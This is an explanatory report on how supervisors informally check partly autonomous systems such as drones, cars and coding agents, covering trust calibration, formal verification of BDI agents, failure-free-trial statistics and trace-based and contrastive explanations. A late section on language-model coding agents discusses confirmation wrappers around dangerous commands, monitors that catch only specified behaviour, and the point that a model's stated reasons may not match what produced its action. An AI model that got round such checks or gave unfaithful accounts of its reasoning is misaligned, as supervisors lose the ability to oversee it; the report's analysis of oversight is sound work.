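# How people informally check partly autonomous systems, and how explanations correct unjustified expectations

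## Partly autonomous systems, their supervisors and informal checking

A partly autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses and carries out some actions itself while a person remains responsible for watching it and stepping in. This report calls that person the supervisor, whether they are an operator, driver, pilot or user. Examples of such systems include cars that steer within their lane, drones that fly a survey route and programs that write software. Supervisors rarely have proof that the system will behave well, so they judge it by watching it, looking over some of its work and asking it for reasons. They then use that judgement to decide how closely to keep watching. They can make mistakes by not correcting a system when it needs correcting, or by taking over when it was doing the right thing.

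When a partly autonomous system does something that surprises its supervisor, the system may have gone wrong, or the supervisor may have had an unjustified expectation. An explanation can help the supervisor tell which.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, trace the name to an analogy with management. A supervisor of people gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Under the strict definition, the computer also closes a control loop by reading its sensors, acting on the world, reading the sensors again and correcting itself without waiting for the person. The person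 sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. A looser definition includes computers that only digest data for display, or that expand a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback to the person. Supervisors may not know which kind they are using, because they see and act through the computer in both cases.

The supervisor works in a cycle, which Sheridan and Hennessy divide into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening where necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, but the lessons of a run affect planning only much later. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds a sixth step, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. A supervisor most needs an explanation at this step, because deciding whether to intervene depends on a view of what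 is going on. The book chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* states explicitly that the operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs human skill.

In very simple systems, the estimate takes no effort because everything relevant is in plain view. Sheridan and Hennessy's example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the door. In a complex system, the supervisor cannot follow all the events at once and might be unable to weigh them all even with full information.

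### Three supervisors

The 1984 report applied the idea to aircraft, ships, power stations and industrial robots. Three present-day cases show how much the supervisor's position can vary.

A driver on a motorway switches on adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front, while lane-keeping steers the car to stay between the lane markings. The driver watches the road and must be ready to brake or steer, sometimes within a second or two. The driver can see most of what the car's sensors detect, but cannot see how the software interprets it and has no time to ask.

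An operator of survey drones marks an area on a map, chooses a height and launches the drones. Each drone then flies its route, takes photographs and may turn back by itself if conditions are poor. The operator follows the flights on a screen, often from a distance and perhaps for several drones at once, so almost everything the operator knows about a drone comes from what it transmits. The operator may have minutes to question or override a drone's decision.

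A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in some software. The agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands. It works alone for a while, then returns a set of changes. The developer could read every line, but there may be more than anyone wants to read, and a change that passes its tests can still rest on a misunderstanding of what the developer wanted. Most mistakes can be reversed if somebody notices them in time, but deleting a database may be permanent.

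### Informal checking

Informal verification, or informal checking, means judging a system by watching it, sampling its results and asking for its reasons, without a proof or a preset pass mark. Most supervisors use some mixture of four methods.

The simplest informal check is to watch the system work. A driver who sees the car wander wherever the lane markings have worn away learns that its lane-keeping probably depends on them. But watching only gives evidence about conditions that happen to arise, and people pay less attention to a machine the longer it goes without failing.

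Spot-checking results takes less time. The drone operator opens a handful of photographs to see whether they are sharp, and the developer reads the changes to the payment code closely and skims the rest. Whether a spot check finds a fault depends on how common the fault is. Suppose one photograph in a hundred is blurred and the operator opens twenty at random. The chance that all twenty are sharp is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. A sample of that size will usually miss a fault this rare, though it will usually catch a camera that blurs half its pictures.

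Supervisors also compare the system's behaviour with what they think they would do in its place, and they take a difference as a warning. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, ask whether an agent would make the same decisions as a human operator who had the same information from the agent's sensors. Supervisors who make this comparison informally seldom have the same information as the system. They judge its action by what they would have done with their own information, which may be more or less than the system had.

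Finally, the supervisor can ask the system why it acted as it did. *The "Why did you do that?" Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that lets a robot's user ask this question and receive an answer in ordinary language. Dennis and Fisher's group had earlier suggested that users who query an agent in this way could "convince themselves over time" that it reasons competently. But an answer can be convincing without reporting what produced the behaviour, so a user can become convinced of something untrue.

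Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to show that a model of a system always satisfies a stated property, for instance that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Informal checking covers only the runs and results that the supervisor happened to examine, but these come from the actual machine in its actual surroundings. A proof may apply only to components or to simplified models of the whole system, as *Autonomics* (2019) points out.

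### Mental models and unjustified expectations

A supervisor can be surprised by a system only if they already have a mental model of it, which is a working idea of what information the system has, what its goals are and what it will do. Operators need a mental model because training cannot cover every situation. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that people who learn to run a system pick up fixed procedures and also some understanding of its nature, which they use to work out what to do when no procedure fits.

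A supervisor's mental model of a system may be inaccurate, and even the designer's may be, since the system's parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. A supervisor who checks an odd event against the manual may therefore only be comparing one imperfect model with another. Mental models are also hard to study, because people often cannot describe their own and may act in ways that contradict the description they give. Sheridan and Hennessy propose studying them indirectly, by asking operators how likely the system is to respond in each possible way to a given action and then comparing the answers with what happens. An operator who makes many confident predictions that turn out wrong is overconfident and needs better training or information. They mention that US weather forecasters had by then worked with probabilities and this kind of feedback for about 15 years.

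An unjustified expectation is a prediction about a system that its design, its information or its record does not support. A driver has one if she counts on her car to stop at red lights when its makers never built it to detect them. So does a developer who expects a coding agent to follow a team convention that isn't written anywhere the agent can read. Whether an expectation is justified depends on its support, not on whether it comes true. The driver may meet only green lights for a month, and a well-supported expectation can fail when a part that has worked for years breaks.

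### Trust and reliance

Supervisors act on their expectations by checking or not checking. Research on this distinguishes trust, the attitude that a system will help in an uncertain situation, from reliance, which is acting on the system without checking it. The distinction follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See found that earlier writers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk or the state of being at risk. They arrange these meanings in a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

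People's behaviour does not directly show how much they trust a system, because other factors also affect whether they rely on it. Lee and See give the case of operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, a supervisor with four drones in the air may leave one unchecked because the other three keep her busy, whether or not she trusts it. Reliance also comes in degrees, since a person can leave one function to a system and closely monitor another.

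Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also describe trust as having good resolution if it changes appreciably when the system's capability does, and as specific if it attaches to particular functions. A drone operator might have good reason to trust an aircraft's navigation but no reason to trust its battery gauge, so a single level of trust in the whole aircraft would be wrong for at least one of them.

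Overreliance is accepting what a system does when the system is wrong. The term describes what a person does on a particular occasion, which may result from overtrust or from other causes, such as haste. The opposite failure, which Lee and See call disuse, is rejecting help that the system could competently give. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, and only indirectly on how trustworthy it is. An operator who doubts a sound system will spend time checking its low-level functions, and past some point will prefer to do the job by hand. An operator may also step in too rarely because the system has always done well before.

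Predicting a system is only part of trusting it. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish between whether an action's consequences are predictable and whether they are desirable. For example, a drone that turned back after exactly ten minutes on every flight would be predictable but of little use for a survey that takes thirty minutes.

### An invented example: the drone that turns back

In this invented example, a supervisor sends a drone to photograph a river embankment in ten parallel strips. After the seventh strip, the drone flies home. This surprises the supervisor because the air is still where she is standing, she fitted a charged battery before take-off, and the drone finished the same route last week. Her screen shows the drone's position and its photographs, but not its battery reading or the messages it receives.

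The drone's program is a BDI agent, which chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). A belief here is a stored statement that the program treats as true, such as "the battery is at 60 per cent". The designers intended the drone to return early if a wind warning is in force for the survey area, or if the battery has fallen below half and the remaining charge will not cover the rest of the route and the flight home.

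In case A, the drone has received a wind warning for the embankment by radio, and the supervisor has not seen it. The drone's belief is true, its rule is sensible and it is right to turn back. Her expectation was unjustified because the information the drone had did not support it, though she reasoned well enough from what she could see.

In case B there is no wind warning and the agent is at fault in one of two ways. The battery sensor may be stuck at 10 per cent when the true charge is 60, so the agent's rule is sound but its belief about the charge is false. Or the sensor may correctly report 45 per cent, which is ample for the last three strips and the flight home. The agent's belief is then true, but its programmed rule is wrong because it lacks the final condition and sends the drone back whenever the charge drops below half. Either way, the supervisor's expectation does not need correcting,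 since she was right that the drone could have finished.

The two cases look the same from the ground. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, point out that a running system's actions are its only externally visible effects, while a disagreement about them may stem from what the system perceived, which plans it has or which plan takes priority. Watching the drone more closely would not help the supervisor, and the seven strips of photographs may be flawless in either case. Comparing the flight with her own plan would alert her in both cases without showing which one she is in. Programmers face a similar difficulty. Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, notes that programmers typically discover a defect when a program behaves unexpectedly, so they have to explain the behaviour to find the cause. Sound programs can also behave unexpectedly, as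 in case A.

The supervisor needs to know which case she is facing, because the two require opposite responses. If she overrides the drone in case A, she sends it into dangerous wind. If she accepts its return in case B, the embankment stays half surveyed and the drone makes its next flight with the same fault. It is natural to ask the drone why it came back, but a single answer may not be enough. Suppose it reports that its battery was at 10 per cent. If the sensor is stuck, that report accurately describes how the program reached its decision, even though the battery is still more than half full. Koeman and colleagues remark that an agent's beliefs may be incomplete or incorrect. The supervisor learns from the answer that she should check the battery, but she still has to take it out and measure it.

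### Kinds of evidence

Finding out whether supervisors in her position reach the right answer, and whether explanations help them, takes several kinds of evidence. Theory and algorithms can establish what a method of explanation would find under stated assumptions, for example that a series of questions and answers must eventually reach the stuck sensor. They don't establish whether a busy person would follow the exchange to its end.

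Controlled experiments are suited to showing cause and effect because researchers can give an explanation to some participants and withhold it from others, and in a simulator they can choose when the system fails. But this control makes the experiments less realistic. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that small laboratory tasks may miss critical conditions and that their results are hard to extend to full-scale operations. They consider experienced participants essential.

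Usage records from systems in service show what supervisors do in their own work, such as how often they interrupt a system or let it run. Surveys show what supervisors think they do, which may be different. It is hard to infer causes from either, because sites and users differ in many ways at once. Sheridan and Hennessy found this problem in process plants, where no two plants had the same equipment, and management and training tended to differ too.

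Accident and incident investigations reconstruct single events in detail, so they can show that a particular failure is possible and how it unfolded, including what the supervisor believed at the time if investigators ask soon enough. Because they begin from cases in which something went wrong, they cannot show how common the failure is. In 1984, standard incident reports also did not routinely record what an analyst would need to judge how person and machine had performed together. Sheridan and Hennessy advised combining methods, by taking questions from real systems into the laboratory and then testing the answers in real systems.

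## What formal proof and testing leave the supervisor to judge

The supervisor on the embankment cannot tell a sound decision from a fault by watching the drone, but its makers could have removed some faults before she bought it. They can prove things about the drone's decision-making program, and fly the drone many times and count the failures.

### Separating decisions from control

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe a way to prove properties of a system in which an agent makes the decisions. Their method relies on a common three-layer design. The bottom layer is hardware, such as sensors and motors. The middle layer is control software, such as an autopilot, which makes continuous small adjustments. The top layer is the agent, which makes the occasional large choices. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot flies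 there. The agent steps in again only if a new situation arises, a new decision is due or the control software seems to be working irregularly.

The agent exchanges little information with the layers below it. It sends them instructions, such as an order to move to a certain position, and receives short statements that it stores as beliefs. Dennis and colleagues, who applied the method to satellites, put a translating program between the agent and these layers. The control system might record a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent learns only whether a thruster is broken.

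The drone's agent could likewise work from three yes-or-no statements: a wind warning is in force, the battery is below half, and the remaining charge will not cover the rest of the route and the flight home. Pressures and positions can take infinitely many values, but three such statements combine in only eight ways, so it is feasible to check the agent exhaustively.

### Checking the agent against every input

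Engineers using this method first describe the agent and list every input it can receive from outside. They then check the agent against all possible combinations of those inputs. Next, they write what they know or assume about the rest of the system as logical statements, and combine these with the result of the check to draw conclusions about the whole system. They repeat the relevant step whenever they change the agent or learn more about its surroundings.

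The second step uses model checking, a computer search through everything a program could do. Fisher, Dennis and Webster search the agent program itself, rather than the simplified model that engineers often use. They run it on special software that can go back to an earlier point and take another path. Whenever the agent requests new information, a stand-in for the outside world picks an input at random. The checker follows a separate branch for each input that could have been picked. If the agent breaks a required property on any branch, the checker returns that run as a counterexample.

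For the drone, the designers might require this property:

□(A return → (B wind ∨ (B low ∧ B short)))

The symbol □ means "at every moment", A marks an action the agent has just taken, and B marks something it believes. The arrow means "only if", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". So the drone may turn back early only if it believes there is a wind warning, or believes both that the battery is low and that the charge will fall short. Suppose the program has the faulty rule from case B, which sends the drone home whenever the battery drops below half. The search will reach a branch where the drone turns back with a low battery, even though it has enough charge to finish and there is no wind warning. A test pilot might fly for weeks before meeting that combination. Once the search has found it, the makers can repair the rule.

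Dennis and colleagues had already tested their satellite program in simulation and on hardware when they ran the checker, and they still found cases the program didn't handle. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe another bug, in which a satellite that received new orders while recovering from a fuel leak could try to move to two places at once.

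The search takes longer as inputs multiply. One satellite check covered 33 states and took ten seconds on a laptop when no thruster could fail. A similar check covered 16,609 states and took nearly 79 minutes when any of the three thrusters could fail. To check another property, Dennis and colleagues let only one thruster fail because the full version was too large to build in a reasonable time.

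### What the proof does not cover

A successful check proves only that the agent chooses as required if it holds given beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit deliberately. They argue that nobody can model the real world precisely, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. They also point out that people judge one another similarly, regarding a person's conduct as safe if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could see.

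The proof therefore cannot show that the agent's beliefs are true. If the drone's battery sensor sticks at 10 per cent, the agent believes that the charge is low and will run out too soon, so it turns back, as the property allows. A proof would rule out the faulty rule as the cause of the drone's return, but the supervisor would still have to decide whether the cause was a wind warning she had not seen or a broken sensor.

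Engineers have to add assumptions to get from a system's beliefs to facts about the world. In one worked example, Dennis and colleagues proved that a robot searching a grid of squares for an earthquake survivor will find the person, provided that its sensors detect a person exactly when the robot and the person are in the same square, that its motors take it where it believes it is going, and that the person stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other. A supervisor can use an explicit list like this to ask which assumptions hold today.

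The engineers may also model the environment incorrectly. They choose which inputs to include, and the checker never explores the ones they leave out. The satellite proofs, for example, exclude corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. Adding probabilities doesn't necessarily help. In a talk also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) warned that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much.

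Finally, the property may not be what people need. The formula above forbids the drone to turn back without good reason, but a drone that never turned back, even in a gale, would satisfy it, so the designers need a second property requiring it to return when it should. Translating existing rules into logic also takes interpretation. Fisher, Dennis and Webster took three rules from British air regulations: an aircraft meeting another head-on must turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and an aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission. Their formula for left turns near an aerodrome covers only turns made as part of navigation. Someone reading the proof has to agree with that interpretation before accepting that the aircraft obeys the rule.

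### What failure-free trials show

Testing uses the real sensors, motors and surroundings that the proof leaves out. Its weakness is that a clean record says less than most people expect. Suppose each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n missions without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take as the 95 per cent upper bound the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any higher failure rate would produce so clean a record less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives approximately

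p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 50 good missions the bound is 3/50, or 6 per cent (5.8 per cent without the approximation). A supervisor who has watched her drone fly 50 perfect surveys cannot exclude, at this level of confidence, that it fails on about one mission in seventeen. To bring the bound down to one in a thousand, she would need 3,000 clean missions. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use it before they call a technique safe because no patient has yet come to harm.

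The bound is a worst case, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it out of caution can backfire when people use it in later decisions. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a stated prior (a spread of beliefs about the failure rate before the trials) and updates it with the results. They add that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates. After 50 clean missions, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely puts the chance of failure on the next mission at 1 in 52, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts it at about 1 in 100. A supervisor usually knows something relevant, such as how the same model has performed elsewhere, and Winkler and colleagues argue for using that knowledge openly.

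All these figures assume independent trials and unchanged conditions. Fifty flights over the same embankment on calm days are evidence of how the drone performs there in calm weather. If it flew them all with one battery, they provide little evidence about how batteries vary. A software update may change the failure rate, so the old record may not apply to the new version. The figures also assume that someone could have noticed a failure. A mission may count as clean only because nobody looked at the photographs.

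### The miles needed to demonstrate road safety

The same arithmetic requires far more testing when failures are rare and grave. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety if driving were the only evidence. Their benchmark was the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again, with 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

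That is a lower bound, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million failure-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers on those. By the end of 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Driverless fleets have since gone much further, but the distances Kalra and Paddock calculated still depend on the same assumptions, including that all the miles are trials of one system. That is harder to assume when a fleet needs years to drive them, because its software and routes will probably change along the way.

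### Why people stay in charge

Because neither proof nor testing establishes beforehand whether a system is safe, companies and regulators often keep a person in charge while it is in use. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, California required a trained driver behind the wheel of any autonomous vehicle on its public roads, and developers almost always used such drivers in their tests.

A human supervisor also fits the way authorities already approve machines. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe certification as a negotiation in which an applicant tries to convince a legal authority that it has examined and dealt with the relevant risks. In aviation, the safety argument usually assumes that a pilot with suitable information and abilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and it rarely examines the pilot's choices further. An applicant who replaces the pilot with an autonomous agent can no longer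 assume this and has to supply evidence about the agent instead. Fisher, Dennis and Webster see this as an advantage, because an agent's intentions can be inspected in detail, unlike a pilot's.

Responsibility is another reason. If a drone damages a house, the owner wants someone to answer for it, and a named supervisor is an obvious candidate, even if she could not realistically have prevented the damage.

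People are also needed for situations that nobody specified. Fisher noted in 2021 that current approaches to assurance often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that will not change during the system's life. This assumption is reasonable for a machine in a known environment but doubtful for one that works among people. *How to make robots that we can trust*, a 2017 article by the computer scientist Michael Winikoff in The Conversation, describes a care system whose elderly user wants to go for a walk but should not leave the house alone. The system could let the person go, prevent them from leaving or tell someone. The choice involves safety, independence and privacy, and designers who had not thought about how to weigh them could hardly have specified the right answer as a property to prove. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2017), Lyons,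 Clark and colleagues also expect autonomous systems to be difficult to verify. They have in mind military robots, which may have to operate in hostile and complex surroundings.

### Convincing oneself by asking for reasons

Informal checking could fill part of the gap that formal proof leaves, if Dennis and colleagues are right that users who question an agent can convince themselves over time of its competence. The researchers also want a system to explain its choices after an accident or near miss, including what information it had and what it was trying to achieve.

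A proof takes the agent's beliefs as given, while an explanation can show the supervisor what those beliefs were on a particular occasion. She can then check them against the battery itself or the weather forecast. One answer may also reveal more than one successful flight. If the drone reports that it always turns back below half charge, the supervisor learns a rule that affects every future mission and can object to it at once, whereas fifty uneventful flights on full batteries might never have exposed it.

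But the claim holds only if the answers report what actually produced the behaviour and users become convinced only when they should. BDI agents are well placed to meet the first condition, because they can build an explanation from the stored beliefs and plans that led to the action. Dennis and colleagues offer the claim as a reason for building agents with explicit reasons, but their paper tests programs, not users, so it provides no evidence on the second condition. If a user has heard 50 answers and learned only that each sounded sensible, the rule of three still allows bad answers up to about 6 per cent of the time, much as it allows bad flights after 50 good ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who watch and question a system end up with sound trust in it.

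*Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2018) asks when people will trust such systems appropriately, which is a stricter standard than feeling convinced. Winikoff proposes three prerequisites that he calls necessary, but meeting them may not be enough. He discusses explanation, formal verification and recourse, which is a way for someone harmed by a system's decision to seek redress. His 2017 article lists explanations, recourse and human values. On this account, a supervisor who receives excellent explanations may still lack good grounds for trust, for instance if nobody has verified the system or if she alone will bear the consequences of its mistakes.

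### Combining proof, simulation and trials with people

One reply to the case for informal checking is that engineers can settle much of what a single method leaves open by combining formal and practical methods. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, tried this on a humanoid robot that hands an object to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. To find out how often the handover succeeds, the researchers used a model checker that calculates probabilities, a physical simulation that ran the robot's real control code, and 100 trials in which ten volunteers each took the object ten times.

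At first the methods disagreed. The model checker gave a success rate of almost 100 per cent, the simulation gave 80 per cent, and the volunteers completed 88 of 100 handovers. The disagreement led the researchers to find flaws in both the formal model and the simulation. The formal model did not allow for the robot dropping the object, while the simulated robot dropped it far too often. The formal model also let the sensors repeat a reading until it was correct, so sensor errors almost never mattered.

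The researchers corrected both models using failure rates from the trials. The simulation then gave a success rate of 87.8 per cent and the model checker 88.0 per cent. They concluded that the robot met the 60 per cent requirement suitable for a research laboratory but missed the 95 per cent they had set for a factory.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted two of the methods to match the third. They acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar figure. With a hundred trials, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 80 to 94 per cent, so agreement to a fraction of a point does not make the estimate that precise. Most of the volunteers had experience with robots, and all had practised and were trying to succeed.

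The better evidence for combining methods is that each found faults the others missed. One of 500 simulated handovers failed because the robot's control code crashed, which never happened in the trials with volunteers. The robot was also supposed to start at a restricted speed. The formal model had no speed settings, so it could not check this requirement, which the robot broke in 20 of the 98 trials that tested it. The simulation recorded no violations of the rule that the robot must hand over the object when the person is ready, but there were ten in 98 trials with volunteers. The researchers traced the difference to their own definition of readiness. The simulation counted a person as ready whenever the sensors registered them as ready, which hid every sensor error.

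The trials could not show whether the robot would hold on to the object when a person was not ready to take it, because every volunteer was ready. Fifty-three simulated handovers tested this without a failure, but by the rule of three, the failure rate could still be near 6 per cent, even in the simulator.

Fisher recommends a similar division of labour, with proof for the agent's decisions, simulation and testing for the control software, and practical tests of the whole system. He remarks that whole-system tests often give users and regulators more confidence. These tests are the most realistic but usually the fewest, so they can reassure people more than their number warrants. Combining the methods can leave a supervisor with fewer and better-defined doubts, but it cannot show whether the battery sensor is working on a particular afternoon.

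### Agents driven by language models

Formal methods can establish much less about the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. Fisher, Dennis and Webster warned in 2013 that systems controlled by neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training, often act for opaque reasons and are hard to analyse. A language model is a very large neural network. It has no separate list of beliefs and plans for a formula to refer to, and its written account of its reasons is another output, which may not match what produced the action. Fisher advised in 2021 that learned components should recognise patterns and that agents with explicit reasons should make the decisions. In a coding agent, the learned component makes the decisions instead.

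Engineers can still prove things about the ordinary software around the model by treating the model as Fisher, Dennis and Webster treat the outside world, as a source of any possible input. For example, a small program might carry out the model's commands but require the developer to confirm any command on a list of dangerous ones, such as deleting a database. Its makers could prove that no listed command ever runs without confirmation, whatever text the model produces. The proof would still hold if the model were replaced, because it assumes nothing about the model. But it would not cover a harmful command missing from the list, or a developer who confirms without reading. Fisher criticises a related habit as far too popular: building a system, letting it act freely and adding a monitor to flag bad behaviour. Like the list, such a monitor can catch only behaviour that somebody thought to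 specify.

Engineers can also check the code an agent writes. A proof tool can test whether code satisfies a precise specification, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Someone who asks for a bug fix in a sentence of English has no such specification, and would need to judge whether any formal version captured what they meant. For everything else, the developer depends on tests and their own reading of the changes. Fifty good fixes put the failure rate below about 6 per cent only if the next task resembles the earlier ones and the model behind the agent hasn't changed.

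## How an explanation finds where supervisor and agent disagree

A drone can give its supervisor the real reason it turned back only if it has kept a record of how it decided. Programmers call this record a trace. It holds the events, beliefs, decisions and actions from one run of an agent, and a program can follow it backwards from a surprising action to whatever led to it. To find out whether her expectation was unjustified, the supervisor also has to compare the agent's reasoning with her own and find where they differ.

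### Answering from the trace

Koeman and colleagues built their "why" button on a tool for programmers. Programmers usually look for a fault by stopping a program at a chosen point and running it forwards from there. Answering a why-question requires working backwards, because the cause came before the action. Saving the agent's entire state at every step would slow the agent down, so the tool stores only the changes and uses them to rebuild the state at any moment.

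The trace must show when the agent forms an intention, which intention it is working on, which plans' conditions hold, which plan it selects and which actions it carries out. It must also show every change to the agent's beliefs and goals. A BDI agent may switch between several intentions, so Koeman and colleagues number each one. Without the numbers, the program might explain an action using a plan the agent was following for another purpose.

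Fixed rules then turn the trace into an answer. The agent acted because it had selected a plan containing that action. It selected the plan because some event called for one and the plan's condition held. It had a belief because it perceived something, because an earlier plan added the belief, or because the programmer supplied it at the start. These steps could lead back to the beginning of the run, so the program stops once it has given the reason for selecting a plan or forming an intention. The user can click for more. In one example, a user who has asked why a robot lifted some rubble can then ask why it believed it was at position (5, 5).

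Users need this selection because a full log is very long. One printed excerpt uses seven entries to record little more than a robot adopting the goal of holding some rubble. Koeman and colleagues pick out the entries that link directly to the action and skip the many in between. They also leave out the success of a plan's earlier steps, since they think few users would count this as part of an explanation. Long logs also burden computers. Koeman and colleagues mention an earlier tool for Java programmers that kept everything needed to reproduce a run, and its makers considered it unsuitable for runs longer than a few minutes.

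The last step puts the answer into ordinary language. For each application, somebody writes a dictionary pairing the program's terms with English phrases, so that "enactRoute(route2, t2)" becomes "enact route2 with target t2". Koeman and colleagues tried this on a prototype drone program for inspecting oil rigs. The program's developers thought the explanations would help their users, who are experts in flying drones, but the users did not evaluate the explanations.

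The dictionary can turn an accurate trace into a misleading answer. If the embankment drone's designers translate "the remaining charge will not cover the rest of the route and the flight home" as "battery nearly empty", the supervisor will imagine an emergency when the drone has only a few minutes less charge than it needs.

The prototype also leaves out questions about why something did not happen. This matters to the supervisor on the embankment, who is more surprised that the drone did not photograph the three strips than that it flew home.

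### An answer made of goals, beliefs and preferences

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues start from research on how people explain their own actions. People mention what they wanted, what they believed and what they liked or disliked. The psychologist Bertram Malle calls these likes and dislikes "valuings", and the researchers treat them as preferences between options. They extract all three kinds of reason from a tree of goals and plans.

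Their running example is an agent that wants coffee at a university. It can get coffee in three ways:

- **Kitchen:** The coffee is free but poor, and the machine needs a staff card. The agent gets a card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The card can be its own, if it has one, or a colleague's, if one is available.
- **Ann's office:** The coffee is free and decent, but Ann must be in. The agent goes to the office, takes a coffee pod and makes coffee.
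- **Shop:** The coffee is good but expensive, so the agent needs money. It goes to the shop, pays and gets coffee.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

To find the relevant goals, the method climbs the tree from the action to the top. It skips any goal that merely offers a choice, such as "get coffee", because the option chosen is more informative. This leaves one goal, getting kitchen coffee. The method then collects the beliefs that made the action possible. Here, the agent believed that a staff card was available and that it had its own card. The method adds beliefs that ruled out other options, in this case that Ann was not in her office. Where another option was open, the method infers that the agent preferred the one it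 took. The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee. These six factors make up the full answer.

The preferences this method reports describe the program, which may not do what its designers wanted. If a programming mistake made the drone fly home when it should have carried on, the method would report that the drone preferred flying home. *Why Bad Coffee?* reduces this problem by rating each option for quality, price and distance. An answer can then add that the agent accepted worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer, which is a reason the reader can disagree with. Answers can also mention failed attempts. If Ann leaves for a meeting before the agent arrives, and the agent goes to the shop instead, it reports that it tried to get office coffee first.

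Winikoff and colleagues found some evidence that explanations should include preferences. They asked 109 people to rank five possible explanations of the coffee agent's behaviour, and the two most popular both included preferences. But a bare statement that this was the best coffee available came last in two of the three groups, so mentioning a preference is not enough. These rankings measure what people like to be told, which may differ from what helps them predict the agent.

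### Naming the expected action

When people ask why something happened, they often have a particular alternative in mind. A contrastive question states that alternative: "Why X instead of F?" F, the foil, is what the asker expected.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses the foil to narrow the explanation. His method finds the lowest point in the tree that lies above both the agent's action and the foil, where the agent chose between them. Anything that applies equally to both cannot explain the choice, so the explanation omits it.

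Suppose the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Both actions are ways of getting a card for the kitchen machine. The agent would have wanted kitchen coffee whichever card it used, and neither Ann's absence nor the price of shop coffee affected the choice of card. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred using it to borrowing one.

The method also leaves out whatever made the agent's earlier actions possible. Winikoff reasons that someone who asks about an action has accepted everything before it. Every answer depends on the trace as well as the tree, so if someone asks why the agent did something that is not in the trace, the only answer is that the agent didn't do it.

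How much a foil shortens the answer depends on where it lies in the tree. The question "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" concerns a choice at the very top, so the same rules would return all six factors. If the asker names no foil, Winikoff combines the answers for every action that could have replaced the one taken, which also returns all six factors in the coffee example. So a supervisor gets the shortest answer by naming a close alternative in the question.

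To measure how much a foil shortens an answer, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and at most five branches at any point. He based these limits on a published tree with 22 nodes. For every action in every tree, he generated a run that included it and compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil. The longer the full answer, the more a foil shortened it. Once the full answer exceeded about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed at roughly the same length. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition.

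This is good evidence that the method can work for larger agents, at least if their trees resemble the random ones. However, some answers may be long even when the median is short, and counting factors does not measure how well people understand an answer. People's reactions were more mixed when Winikoff showed them contrastive answers.

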